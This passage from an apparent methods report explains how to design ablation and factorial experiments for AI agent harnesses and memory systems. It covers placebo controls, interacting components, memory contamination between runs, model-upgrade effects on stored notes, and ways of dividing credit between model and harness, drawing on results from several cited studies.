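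Jarmak recommends including an arm that retries once. The retry signal has to be one that a deployed agent could see, such as a compiler error or a failing test. If the hidden grader triggers the retry, the arm has help that users would not have.

*Co-Sight Harness* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on 120 business cases. The basic agent completed 50% of them. With a longer prompt and more retries, to match the full system's computing use, it completed 60%. The full system completed 90%. Extra computing alone therefore accounts for about 10 of the 40 points gained.

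Configurations with equal limits can still do different amounts of work. Both of Lewis's configurations had the same window and time limit, but the treatment took 6,517 turns in total and the control took 3,280, because many control runs ended early. This isn't a flaw if testers claim that a component keeps the agent working, since the extra turns are part of that effect and matching them would remove it. But if they claim that the component helps the agent work better, they need an arm that takes the same number of turns without it.

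Researchers can also keep the model's instructions the same when they change the harness. In *HarnessMinusMinus*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that saves tokens by carrying out steps the model has already decided on. On 98 programming problems, the controller cut Codex's use from about 66,700 tokens per task to 47,000 with no change in the pass rate. An instruction to save tokens can't explain that difference, because they gave it to the model in both the original and the modified harnesses.

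### Placebo components

Removing written guidance also shortens the prompt, and a model may respond to a prompt's length or format as well as its advice. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested "skills", sets of written instructions added to the prompt, on data-science tasks. One control replaced the skill with instructions for setting up office supplies, using the same format and wrapper and keeping the length within 1% of the real skill's. If the agent does better with the real skill than with this control, the skill's content helped.

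The study calls the office-supply text "a control, not a harmless placebo", because irrelevant instructions can change a model's behavior. Testers should also run the agent with no added text. A hypothetical experiment with a to-do tool shows why. It has 1,000 tasks, and each arm runs once.

| Arm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No to-do tool | 50% |
| No to-do tool, equally long irrelevant instructions | 47% |
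| No to-do tool, one retry after a failing test | 55% |
| To-do tool with its instructions | 56% |

The agent scores 9 points higher with the tool than with the irrelevant instructions, but 3 of those points come from the instructions making the agent worse. The tool adds 6 points to the plain agent's score. A single retry adds 5, and with a standard error of about 1.1 points, the experiment can't show that the tool is better than a retry. The developers might still keep the tool if it costs less than a retry.

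For a planning tool, a closer placebo would accept the plan but never show it to the model again. If this version worked as well as the real one, the benefit would come from writing the plan, and the harness could stop adding it to every prompt. The effect of who writes the plan needs a separate test.

### Components that can replace each other

Removing one component at a time can be misleading when either of two components can make up for the loss of the other, as Fan and colleagues' results for Nemotron 550B with a 32k window show. The table gives the share of SWE-bench tasks solved. The stubs here come with the recall tool.

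| | No summaries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **No stubs** | 6.4% | 58.4% |
| **Stubs** | 53.6% | 55.6% |

Starting from the full system, removing the summaries lowers the score by 2.0 points, and removing the stubs raises it by 2.8. An engineer who saw only these two results might delete both components, and the score would then fall to 6.4%. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the full system inserts stubs earlier than the version without summaries.)

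Adding each component separately to the bare harness would have prevented the mistake, since stubs alone add 47.2 points and summaries alone add 52.0. The opposite pattern occurs when two components work only together, so that adding either one alone gains nothing but removing either one loses the whole gain. Testers who both add and remove each component will notice either pattern, because the two estimates disagree.

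The estimated effect of removing a component also depends on faults elsewhere in the harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested a harness built around six checks that a job is complete. With a model of 0.75 billion parameters, those checks raised the score by only 0.080, with an interval that included zero. Removing a different rule, which interrupts repeated failing calls, lowered the score by 0.411 and left eight of 18 tasks with an empty folder. The study traces these repeated calls to a directory listing that failed because the path lacked quotation marks. Fixing that command might make the rule look much less valuable.

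A component can also seem essential because developers built the rest of the harness around it. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an automatic process that raised a harness's score from 72.4 to 80.8 points on a set of office, web and coding tasks. Removing the improved prompts from the finished harness lowered the score by 1.5 points. The process was not rerun without prompts. It might then have put the same advice into another component, so a harness developed without those prompts from the start could have scored less than 1.5 points below the finished one.

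Ranking components by the size of these losses needs a separate test. *YouRA* (2026) removed four parts of a research agent one at a time across 30 combinations of model and task. It concludes that every part contributes but warns that its significance tests do not rank them. *Asclepius* (2026), a study of clinical agents, added three components separately. Over all the data, a self-revising harness gave the largest gain (0.18) and subagents the smallest (0.04). On cases held out from development, subagents scored highest, at 3.97 against a baseline of 3.78, and the self-revising harness scored only 3.82.

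### Testing pairs without testing everything

To test a pair of components, testers run the agent with both, with each alone and with neither. Eight components form 28 pairs, so most teams have to choose which to test. The best candidates are pairs that serve the same purpose, such as two ways of shortening a history, and pairs in which one part uses the other's output. Jarmak's example is a retrieval tool that helps only when a summarizer shortens its results. Removing the tool from the full system measures its value only when the summarizer is present.

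With four components, a full test of every combination takes 16 configurations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight. Call the components A, B, C and D, and write +1 for on and −1 for off. The eight configurations include every combination of A, B and C, and the setting for D is their product:

$$D = A \times B \times C.$$

If components A and B are on and C is off, for example, D is off. Each component is on in half the configurations, and the design keeps each component's average effect separate from the interaction of any two components.

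When testers run only eight of the sixteen configurations, they can't always tell which components interact. D is the product of the other three, so A × B always equals C × D, and an interaction in the results could be between A and B or between C and D. Testers can settle this by running some of the eight missing configurations, or they can rely on what they know about the components if only one of the two pairs could plausibly interact. That knowledge matters in the study, for example, because two of its components used the same program to validate files, so the estimated effect of one partly included the work of the other.

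## Testing whether memory from earlier sessions is the cause

An agent that has worked with the same team for three months often seems to have got better at the job. Its larger memory may be the reason, but the provider may also have released a new model, the hard tasks may be finished, and the users may have learned to word their requests better. Emptying the memory and rerunning some tasks can help test whether memory is the cause. This ablation can go wrong in ways that removing a planning tool can't, because memory changes while the agent runs.

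### How earlier sessions reach a later prompt

The model's weights stay the same between sessions, so anything the agent learned in earlier sessions must be stored outside the model. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent draft a short plan for each task. Their harness then searched a store for the three notes most similar to the plan and put them in the system prompt before the first step. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gets nothing from memory unless it calls a search tool, and it saves rules only after a conversation ends. Agents can also store skills, as Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, did by saving each working routine as a program with a description that let the agent find and reuse it.

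Du points out that an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and what it has written shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes on its first task that a test suite is broken, and saves a note to skip it. The note may hurt its performance on every later task, but would have done no harm if that task had come last. Running the same tasks in a different order can therefore change both what the agent saves and its pass rate.

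Voyager, a Minecraft agent, and Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters, helped make ablations a standard argument for memory. Both used models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Du's survey reports Voyager's 15.3-fold speed advantage inconsistently, once as the slowdown from removing the skill library and once as the lead over earlier Minecraft agents, which differed from Voyager in much more than memory.

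### Four conditions for a valid test

In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which several agents answer a question together and store their reasoning. When a new question resembles an old one, the system adds the old reasoning to the prompt. Across eight datasets of about 100 questions each, turning this recall on raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +4.6. Before the team corrected its mistakes, one dataset showed a gain of 37 points. The team used those mistakes to write four conditions that any memory ablation must meet.

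An ablation can test the effect of memory only if the memory component runs. Son and colleagues found that their system had been writing reasoning that nothing ever read, so both arms of every earlier ablation had run without memory. They now count each use of a component and require the run summary to show a number above zero. They also send one query with memory on and one with it off, and check that recall occurs only when memory is on. An empty result with memory off is not enough, because an unconfigured store also returns nothing.

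If memory persists between runs, earlier runs can affect later scores. When the team reran a test set, the system found its own earlier answers, and in one run all 100 questions already had stored reasoning. On the dataset whose questions share the most names, scores rose with every rerun in all six groups of two or three runs, which would happen by chance about once in 1,700 times. An engineer who had edited the prompt between those runs would have credited the edit for the improvement. Searching the memory store for the test questions before a run shows whether it already contains them.

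A test of memory should change only memory between the two arms. The team's original switch turned off memory, but it also moved the program from a server to a local process and changed where the evidence came from. The 37-point gain came from a repair to the code that extracts multiple-choice answers, which only one arm had received. With the same code in both arms, the gain was 1 point. Comparing the two arms' requests can expose such differences, because the requests should differ in exactly one field.

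That comparison can't reveal an effect of time, and the team ran the arm with memory first in all eight pairs. The system gave up on 20 questions in the arm without memory and on 1 in the other. Nobody can tell whether the missing memory, the order or the time of day was responsible. Leaving out every question that either arm failed to complete cuts the overall gain from 1.5 points to 0.3. In a ninth comparison, which the team did not pool with the others, a server outage hit the last 17 questions of the arm without memory and created an apparent 7-point benefit from memory. Including it would have made the overall gain statistically significant.

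**"The effect exceeds the measurement floor."** The floor is the chance variation between reruns. On two datasets, the team's rerun scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which gave a 95% band of plus or minus 9 to 10 points. All the gains over baselines that the team had planned to report were smaller than that. Resampling the questions within a single run, instead of rerunning, understated the uncertainty by a factor of two.

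But the team did those reruns before it started clearing the memory store between runs. Once it did, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. Much of the earlier variation probably came from leftover memory, so testers should make their runs independent before they measure the floor.

### Tasks on which memory could help

Even a valid ablation can find no effect if the memory contained nothing useful. In Son and colleagues' benchmarks, each question comes with its own evidence, and once the store has been cleared, it contains only reasoning about unrelated questions from the same run. On the six datasets where they checked, recall could have returned something for only 24% of questions. For those 138 questions, the effect was −1.2 points, with an interval from −7.3 to +4.6. The study therefore provides little evidence about memory on tasks that share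 information.

Son and colleagues conclude that when memory raises scores on a benchmark of unrelated questions, the gain is more likely to be an artifact than a real effect. This is a sensible default for remembered facts, but the same good habits can help on unrelated tasks. When Kim and colleagues gave a coding agent notes from other benchmarks, its average score rose by 3.7 points, which they attribute mainly to know-how such as checking work before submitting it. This evidence is thin, because the largest gain, 8.3 points on one of six benchmarks, appears to be a single task out of 12.

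*AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that require history. A simulated spacecraft agent reads 30 turns of past operations and then has to act. Two of the tasks contain the same request to retract a supply line, so an agent without the history can only guess what to do. If the history records that the line was connected, the agent must disconnect it first. If it records only a plan to connect the line, the agent should stow it directly.

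Each setup attempted all 2,240 tasks in the session where it had read the history, and again in a new session that kept only the saved memory. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Setup | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 83.1 | 21.1 |
| Search over stored fragments | 88.6 | 59.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 87.6 | 75.7 |

With the same model, histories and context window, the memory system Mem0 added 4.4 points in the same session and 54.6 in a new one. The same-session test mostly measures context management, because the model could still read the original history. Mem0 looked no better than plain search in that test, but beat it by 16 points in the new session. Testing whether memory from earlier sessions is the cause therefore requires a new session. The 54.6-point gain doesn't predict the gain in ordinary work, because the benchmark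 includes only tasks that depend on the past.

### What to put in the memory's place

Emptying the memory store removes the saved facts, but it also shortens the prompt and may remove a second model's advice. Other controls help separate these effects.

| Control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | Whether the saved content has any effect |
| Irrelevant memory of equal length | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of extra text |
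| Another agent's memory | Whether the agent needs its own history |
| Shuffled entries | Whether it matters which entry belongs to which subject |
| The same facts placed in the prompt | Whether storage and search lose something useful |
| Reminders without a store | Whether kept records matter, or only regular advice |

*VibeMemBench* (2026) shows why irrelevant text is worth testing. It gave coding agents either a useful record from a project's history or a passage of everyday sentences. GLM-5 averaged 77.1 steps per task with no memory, 66.2 with the useful record and 69.3 with the everyday sentences, so irrelevant text produced about 70% of the reduction. The everyday sentences did not raise any model's pass rate. They also differed in length from the record, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

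Two conditions with the same token limit can still have memories of different lengths. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), two conditions had a limit of 2,048 tokens but averaged about 2,000 and 1,500. Testers can avoid this difference by padding the shorter text or by testing the same memory on different tasks. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), the same memories helped in 36.0% of cases where they contained the answer, 6.8% of matched control cases and 9.4% of random ones.

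Replacing an agent's memory can change its behavior even if the new content has no effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replaced a robot agent's memory with one that held a different fact, and 14.2% of outcomes changed. But 13.1% changed when the replacement held the same fact, and 11.9% changed in a sham swap that altered the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount. A tester who ran only the first swap might conclude that the robot relied on the fact.

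Memory built in one setting can also change how an agent tends to behave in another without making it more capable. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026), memory built on one dataset often made an agent more cautious on another but did not reliably improve its decisions. A user could easily attribute that caution to the model.

Shuffling memory entries works as a test only if it breaks the link between the entries and their subjects. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents kept records of their dealings with other agents, some of whom held useful evidence. The control assigned these records to different agents, but 47 of the 144 records about agents with evidence still pointed to an agent with evidence, so the shuffle left about a third of that information in place.

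Putting remembered facts directly in the prompt tests their effect separately from the memory system. When *VibeMemBench* put one useful record for each task in the prompt, the pass rates of four of five models rose by 1.1 to 4.5 points, though every uncertainty interval includes zero. It then tested three of the models with four memory systems that had to build and retrieve records from the same history. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and memory system, the pass rate was no higher than without memory.

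Long records seem to be part of the problem. On 62 cases where a retrieved record full of stray instructions had hurt the agent's performance, deleting those lines recovered 0.60 successes per four attempts, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. These results may still overstate how much memory helps, because the benchmark kept only tasks on which a past record had helped another model.

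### Reminders without a store

In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta ran a second model alongside an agent to keep notes on the task and send reminders. This memory lasts for only one session, but the study also tested a version in which the second model sent reminders without keeping notes, a control that memory tests often lack. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second model was the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and the tasks were simulated customer-service conversations.

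| Setup | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Reminders, no store | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Reminders with a store | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

The full system solved 170 of the 278 tasks, the version without a store solved 169, and the agent alone solved 153. Someone who compared only the full system with the agent alone would credit memory with a gain of 6 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain also appeared without the store, and advice from a stronger model could explain it.

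Wu and colleagues favor the full system because it improved scores in all three domains, while reminders without a store lowered the airline score. The store may well matter for airline tasks, where the agent has to apply rules to facts it learned much earlier. But in telecom, the version without a store scored almost 9 points higher than the full system, and the agent attempted each task only once in each setup.

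### One snapshot before every task

Restoring the same saved memory before every attempt discards whatever the agent added to it during the previous attempt, so the order of the tasks can't change what the agent remembers.

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this snapshot design with a continuing sequence of tasks. The agents first built up memory on household tasks, then moved to simulated science experiments. The table gives average progress on the experiments for three memory systems. An agent with no memory reached 48.8%.

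| Memory system | Saved snapshot restored each time | Sequence starting empty | Sequence starting with saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 51.7% | 50.7% | 22.6% |
| A-Mem | 42.1% | 73.9% | 65.9% |
| ACE | 62.7% | 52.5% | 66.5% |

Mem0's household memory looks slightly helpful in the snapshot test and very harmful in the sequence. Old and new entries may have interfered with each other as they accumulated. Each result comes from a single run, so one bad early entry could also have spoiled the whole sequence. A-Mem's household memory didn't help with the experiments, but the agent apparently learned a great deal during them.

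The snapshot test shows whether the saved content helps with a new task, which is usually what someone explaining a past improvement needs to know. The sequence shows whether starting with that content helps an agent that keeps learning. Order can affect the result, so each repeat of the sequence should use a new random order. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) used fifty orders in some comparisons. It also reported results separately for questions whose evidence had already come up in an earlier question. In one comparison, a version of its memory improved retrieval by 0.9 points on those questions and by 2.1 on the rest, so repeated evidence can't explain most of the gain.

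Some studies let memory carry over on purpose. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, gave agents four attempts at each of 97 banking tasks. In one condition, an agent that failed received the correct sequence of actions, saved a rule and later retried the same task. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 39.7% of the time in this condition, compared with 24.8% without memory. This is good evidence that an agent can use corrections when the same request comes back, but it does not show that the agent would do better on new requests.

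### Old and new model, empty and saved memory

Suppose a coding agent completed 48% of its team's tasks in August and 70% in November. The model changed in October, and the agent's memory grew throughout. The team still has access to the old model, so it can test each model with an empty memory and with a saved one.

The team chooses 200 August tasks that human programmers handled and keeps the requests exactly as users wrote them. It searches the saved memory to make sure it doesn't contain the answer to any task. Before every attempt, the team restores the original code and loads either an empty memory store or the same November snapshot. It keeps the harness the same and runs the four configurations in random order on each task.

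| | Empty memory | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 49% | 56% |
| New model | 61% | 62% |

On these tasks, the new model and the saved memory together raise the pass rate by 13 points. The agent's recorded pass rate rose by 22 points, so about 9 points probably came from easier tasks, better requests or a change in the harness. To test the requests, the team can have someone reword November's requests in the style of August's. If today's agent then completes 63% of the tasks instead of 70%, better requests explain about 7 of the remaining 9 points.

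With one run per configuration and a 13% flip rate, each comparison has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The memory's 7-point benefit to the old model is therefore probably real, but its 1-point benefit to the new model could be chance. The team can't yet conclude that the memory helps the old model more, because the difference between the two gains is less certain than either gain alone. The team also has no good evidence that the memory is responsible for the agent's current performance.

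The snapshot has to include everything that persists, such as notes, skills, the search index and any instruction files the agent edits. If the team clears the notes but leaves a skill library in place, the "empty" configuration still has a memory.

### Notes written by one model and read by another

After an upgrade, the new model usually inherits notes that the old one wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models write notes on 48 invented histories, then tested each model with both sets of notes.

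| Model answering | With its own notes | With the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes. In an earlier check, those notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Goyal and Ray trace about 80% of the lost accuracy to the writing stage, and partly rewriting the notes in the reader's style recovered none of it. The main problem was missing information rather than unfamiliar wording. Averaging the two directions would have hidden this problem, because the gain in one nearly cancels the loss in the other.

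A new model may therefore seem disappointing because its predecessor took poor notes. To check, testers can add a fifth configuration, in which the new model writes its own notes from the same past sessions, but this requires the original session records. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes without those records, accuracy never reached 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the records, Qwen reached that level for 34 of 48 histories, while Llama ran out of output space every time. The two models come from different developers and are similar in size, so the study doesn't directly test a model and its successor.

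An upgrade can also damage the search without changing any notes. Many stores use a separate embedding model to convert each entry into a list of numbers, then look for entries with similar numbers. When Goyal and Ray replaced the embedding model and reconverted every entry, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When only half of the entries were converted, it rose by 5.0 points, and no error message appeared. Testers who want to measure the effect of the main model should keep the embedding model fixed.

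Tablan and colleagues report that Mistral Large improved by 22.4 points when it read Claude Sonnet 5's memory store, and Sonnet improved by 6.6 when it read Mistral's. These gains are relative to having no memory, not to using the model's own notes, so they don't contradict Goyal and Ray. The stores held rules based on correct solutions to the same tasks, which should help almost any model. Kim and colleagues also found that a model did better with another model's notes than with none, but best with its own.

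Notes that helped the old model can harm a stronger one. *VibeMemBench* gave identical records to two models and found 118 cases in which both models' results changed. In 64 of them, one model improved and the other got worse. In 61 of those 64, the model that improved was the one that had done worse without memory. Part of this pattern is probably chance. A model that was unlucky in its four attempts without memory will tend to do better next time whatever it reads, and one that passed all four cannot improve. A second set of runs without memory would show how much of the pattern appears anyway.

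## Crossing models with harnesses and dividing the credit

A company replaces its coding agent's model and harness in the same month, and the agent's pass rate rises from 40% to 70%. The people who chose the model and the people who built the harness both claim the 30 points. If the company can still run the old versions, it can test all four combinations on the same tasks. Suppose it gets these invented results:

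| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 50% |
| **New model** | 45% | 70% |

Statisticians call testing every model in every harness a factorial design. If the harness is changed first, the old model's score rises from 40% to 50%, and switching to the new model then adds 20 points. If the model is changed first, the new model adds only 5 points and the new harness then adds 25. Both orders account for the full 30-point gain, so the harness team can truthfully claim either 10 points or 25.

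The difference between those two figures is the interaction:

$$(70-45)-(50-40)=15.$$

If each change added the same amount with or without the other, the new model in the new harness would pass 40 + 10 + 5 = 55% of the tasks. The other 15 points appear only when both changes are in place.

### Splitting the gain

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts can be added. The harness gets (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points and the model gets (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5. This credits each part with what it adds on its own plus half of the 15-point interaction.

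Splitting the credit equally is a convention. The data show that 15 points needed both changes, but they don't establish that half of those points belong to the harness. The average also doesn't predict the result of any decision, since no single swap in the table changes the pass rate by 17.5 points. Most practical questions can be answered more directly.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would the new harness have helped without the new model? | Yes, by 10 points |
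| What would going back to the old harness cost now? | 25 points |
| What would going back to the old model cost now? | 20 points |
| How much of the gain needed both changes? | 15 points |
| How can a report split the 30 points, if it must? | 17.5 to the harness, 12.5 to the model |

Calculating the average requires running every combination of model and harness. If the company had never run the new model in the old harness, it could calculate the credit only for the order that gives the harness 10 points. With memory as a third part, there are six orders and eight configurations to run.

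An interaction is the difference between two comparisons, so it includes the chance error of both. With 200 tasks and a 13% flip rate, its standard error is about 3.6 points. A 15-point interaction would clearly exceed chance, but a 5-point one could easily be chance.

An interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a harness raises a weak model's pass rate from 50% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 93%. The weak model gains about three times as many percentage points. But the harness multiplies both models' odds of success (passes divided by failures) by about 1.5, so on that scale there is almost no interaction. Analyzing odds can therefore give a different result from analyzing percentage points, especially when some models pass nearly everything.

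### Two models that change places

*Finding the Right Fit* is a real factorial experiment, with five models in four harnesses. Two of the models had these pass rates on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI, an interaction of 38 points. *Finding the Right Fit* scored one run per pairing, and this is among its most extreme contrasts, so luck has probably inflated the interaction. But even if 30% of the tasks changed outcome between reruns, its standard error would be only about 10 points.

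The Shapley value is misleading here. If a company moved from Claude in OpenHands to GPT in PI, it would gain 3 points, which the Shapley value would split into +11 for the model and −8 for the harness. The −8 is the average of a 27-point loss from switching to PI with Claude and an 11-point gain from switching with GPT. But the company no longer uses Claude, so only the gain matters to it, and PI is the best harness tested for GPT.

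The trajectories suggest that such interactions can arise when a harness has a weakness that stops some models but not others. PI's shell has no default time limit, and in 34 PI runs on two of the study's benchmarks, the agent got stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT sets its own time limits on most of its commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Training a model inside one harness can also create interactions.

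*SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific workflows. Neither harness was consistently better across the models.

### From four cells to many

With five models and five harnesses, there is no single old or new version, so researchers compare each option with the overall average. In their MedicalHarness study, Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as

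$$\bar y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here μ is the average of all scores. The main effect of a model, α, is its average over all harnesses minus μ, and the main effect of a harness, β, is its average over all models minus μ. The interaction, γ, is what remains of a pairing's average after subtracting μ, α and β. The residual, ε, is one run's score minus the average for its pairing.

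In the invented table, μ is 51.25, the new model's effect is +6.25 and the new harness's is +8.75. These add up to 66.25, but the new pairing scores 70, so its γ is 3.75. The two harness averages are 17.5 points apart and the two model averages are 12.5 points apart, matching the Shapley values.

Squaring each component and summing over all runs divides the total variance into shares. In the invented table, the harness accounts for 59% of the variance, the model 30% and the interaction 11%. A variance share doesn't show how much of a particular improvement a part produced, since the interaction supplied half of the 30-point gain.

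Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | Share of variance: model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
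| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

Part of the interaction share is chance, because averages of three runs would not exactly match the sum of the main effects even if no model were especially suited to any harness. With 25 pairings and three runs each, chance should raise the interaction share by about a third of the rerun share. For data workflows, that is nearly 13 of the interaction's 14.1 percentage points, so those tasks give little evidence of a real interaction. For the other three kinds of task, the interaction share is more than twice what chance would produce.

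The harness often affected whether the agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and fact-finding tasks, the share of attempts with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation attempts. Someone who saw only the scores might blame the model's medical knowledge for attempts that never produced an answer. On questions that every harness answered, the scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

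### A planned test of the interaction

Starace registered his hypotheses before collecting data. He ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each. One harness used a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan and then carried it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the basic loop and 84% in the three-role harness. The best and worst harnesses were 28 points apart for Opus but only 6 for GPT-5.5. To test whether a harness's effect depends on the language model, Starace compared two statistical models. The first assumes that each harness has the same effect on every language model's odds of answering correctly, and the second lets the effects differ. The second fitted far better (p < 0.0001).

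His prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness held only on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two more structured harnesses. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point figure is right if the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, but the questions that triggered the fault may have been harder.

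The basic loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of the web search and text editor that the other two harnesses had. Those two multiplied Opus's odds of success by 3.3 and 3.6 relative to the basic loop, so almost all of the gap is between harnesses with different tools. Starace acknowledges this confound. The experiment shows that the harnesses affected the models differently, but it can't show that dividing the work among roles helped Opus.

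### How a small share can hide a large effect

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, once each.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

In its analysis, the task explains 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3% and the interaction between model and harness 0.4%. The remaining 65% combines chance with cases in which a particular model or harness suits a particular task. Although the harness explains little of the variance overall, it makes a difference for Inkling. Inkling's solve rate is 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, and its failure rate in Pi is almost twice as high.

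The shares are small because the analysis covers single outcomes, each scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. When half of all attempts pass, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose two harnesses each handle half the attempts, and one passes 55% while the other passes 45%. Each rate is 0.05 from the average, so the variance between the harnesses is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. Almost any team would want a harness that raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, even though the choice of harness explains only 1% of the variance in single outcomes.

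Averaging over many tasks removes most of the variation between single outcomes. The same kind of calculation on the nine pass rates in the table attributes about 80% of the variation to the model, 9% to the harness and 11% to the interaction, which here includes chance. The harness's share rises from 0.3% to 9% even though the data are the same. Wang and colleagues also analyze averages, so their 12% for the harness is comparable with the 9%, not the 0.3%.

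Readers comparing shares from two studies should check whether each one analyzed single outcomes or averages. The difference in points between two harnesses is easier to interpret than a share, and a study that reports shares should report it too.

### Shares depend on which models and harnesses took part

The current version of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, with one attempt per task and partial credit for completed pieces of work. The first version used 106 tasks and different sets of models and harnesses, and a language model did part of the scoring, so results from the two versions should not be mixed.

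Nine of the models score 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap is 39.2 points, mainly because it scores 25.9 in the Goose harness and 34.3 in Nanobot. Adding Qwen's and Goose's main effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of about 50 for Qwen in Goose, so the interaction is about −24 points.

One unusual model can change the whole division of variance. The shares below follow from the published average scores.

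| Included in the calculation | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without Qwen, Gemma and Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Gemma-4-31B is much weaker than the eight models that remain in the third row. Without it, the models are nearly tied and their share falls by more than half. When models are this close in ability, much of the last column may be due to chance. Nanobot is the weakest harness for most models, and dropping it reduces the harness share from 28% to 5%. The individual scores are the same in every row.

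The ratio of harness variance to model variance, which was 7.8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, also depends on which models and harnesses are tested. Wang and colleagues calculated it for finding facts in long histories and got 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with only three of them. A statement such as "the model matters five times as much as the harness" therefore needs a list of the models and harnesses tested.

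Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). Starace predicted this pattern but did not find it on his harder questions. Even so, the full-credit rate of the strongest model in Yao's study, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 points across harnesses.

To test whether the interactions were useful in practice, they chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. Whether a team benefits from matching harnesses to models therefore depends on which of these results it cares about.

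### Ranking systems and ranking models

A leaderboard may support the claim that Claude in one harness beats GPT in another without supporting the claim that Claude is the better model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how well existing data support each kind of claim. Its main dataset contains 29,923 attempts on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models, with each effort setting counted as a separate model.

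They use a measure called reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the scores a study observed and the scores it would get by averaging over every task and harness of the same general kind. In this report's terms, with *M* for model, *T* for task and *H* for harness, their formula for ranking models on one benchmark is

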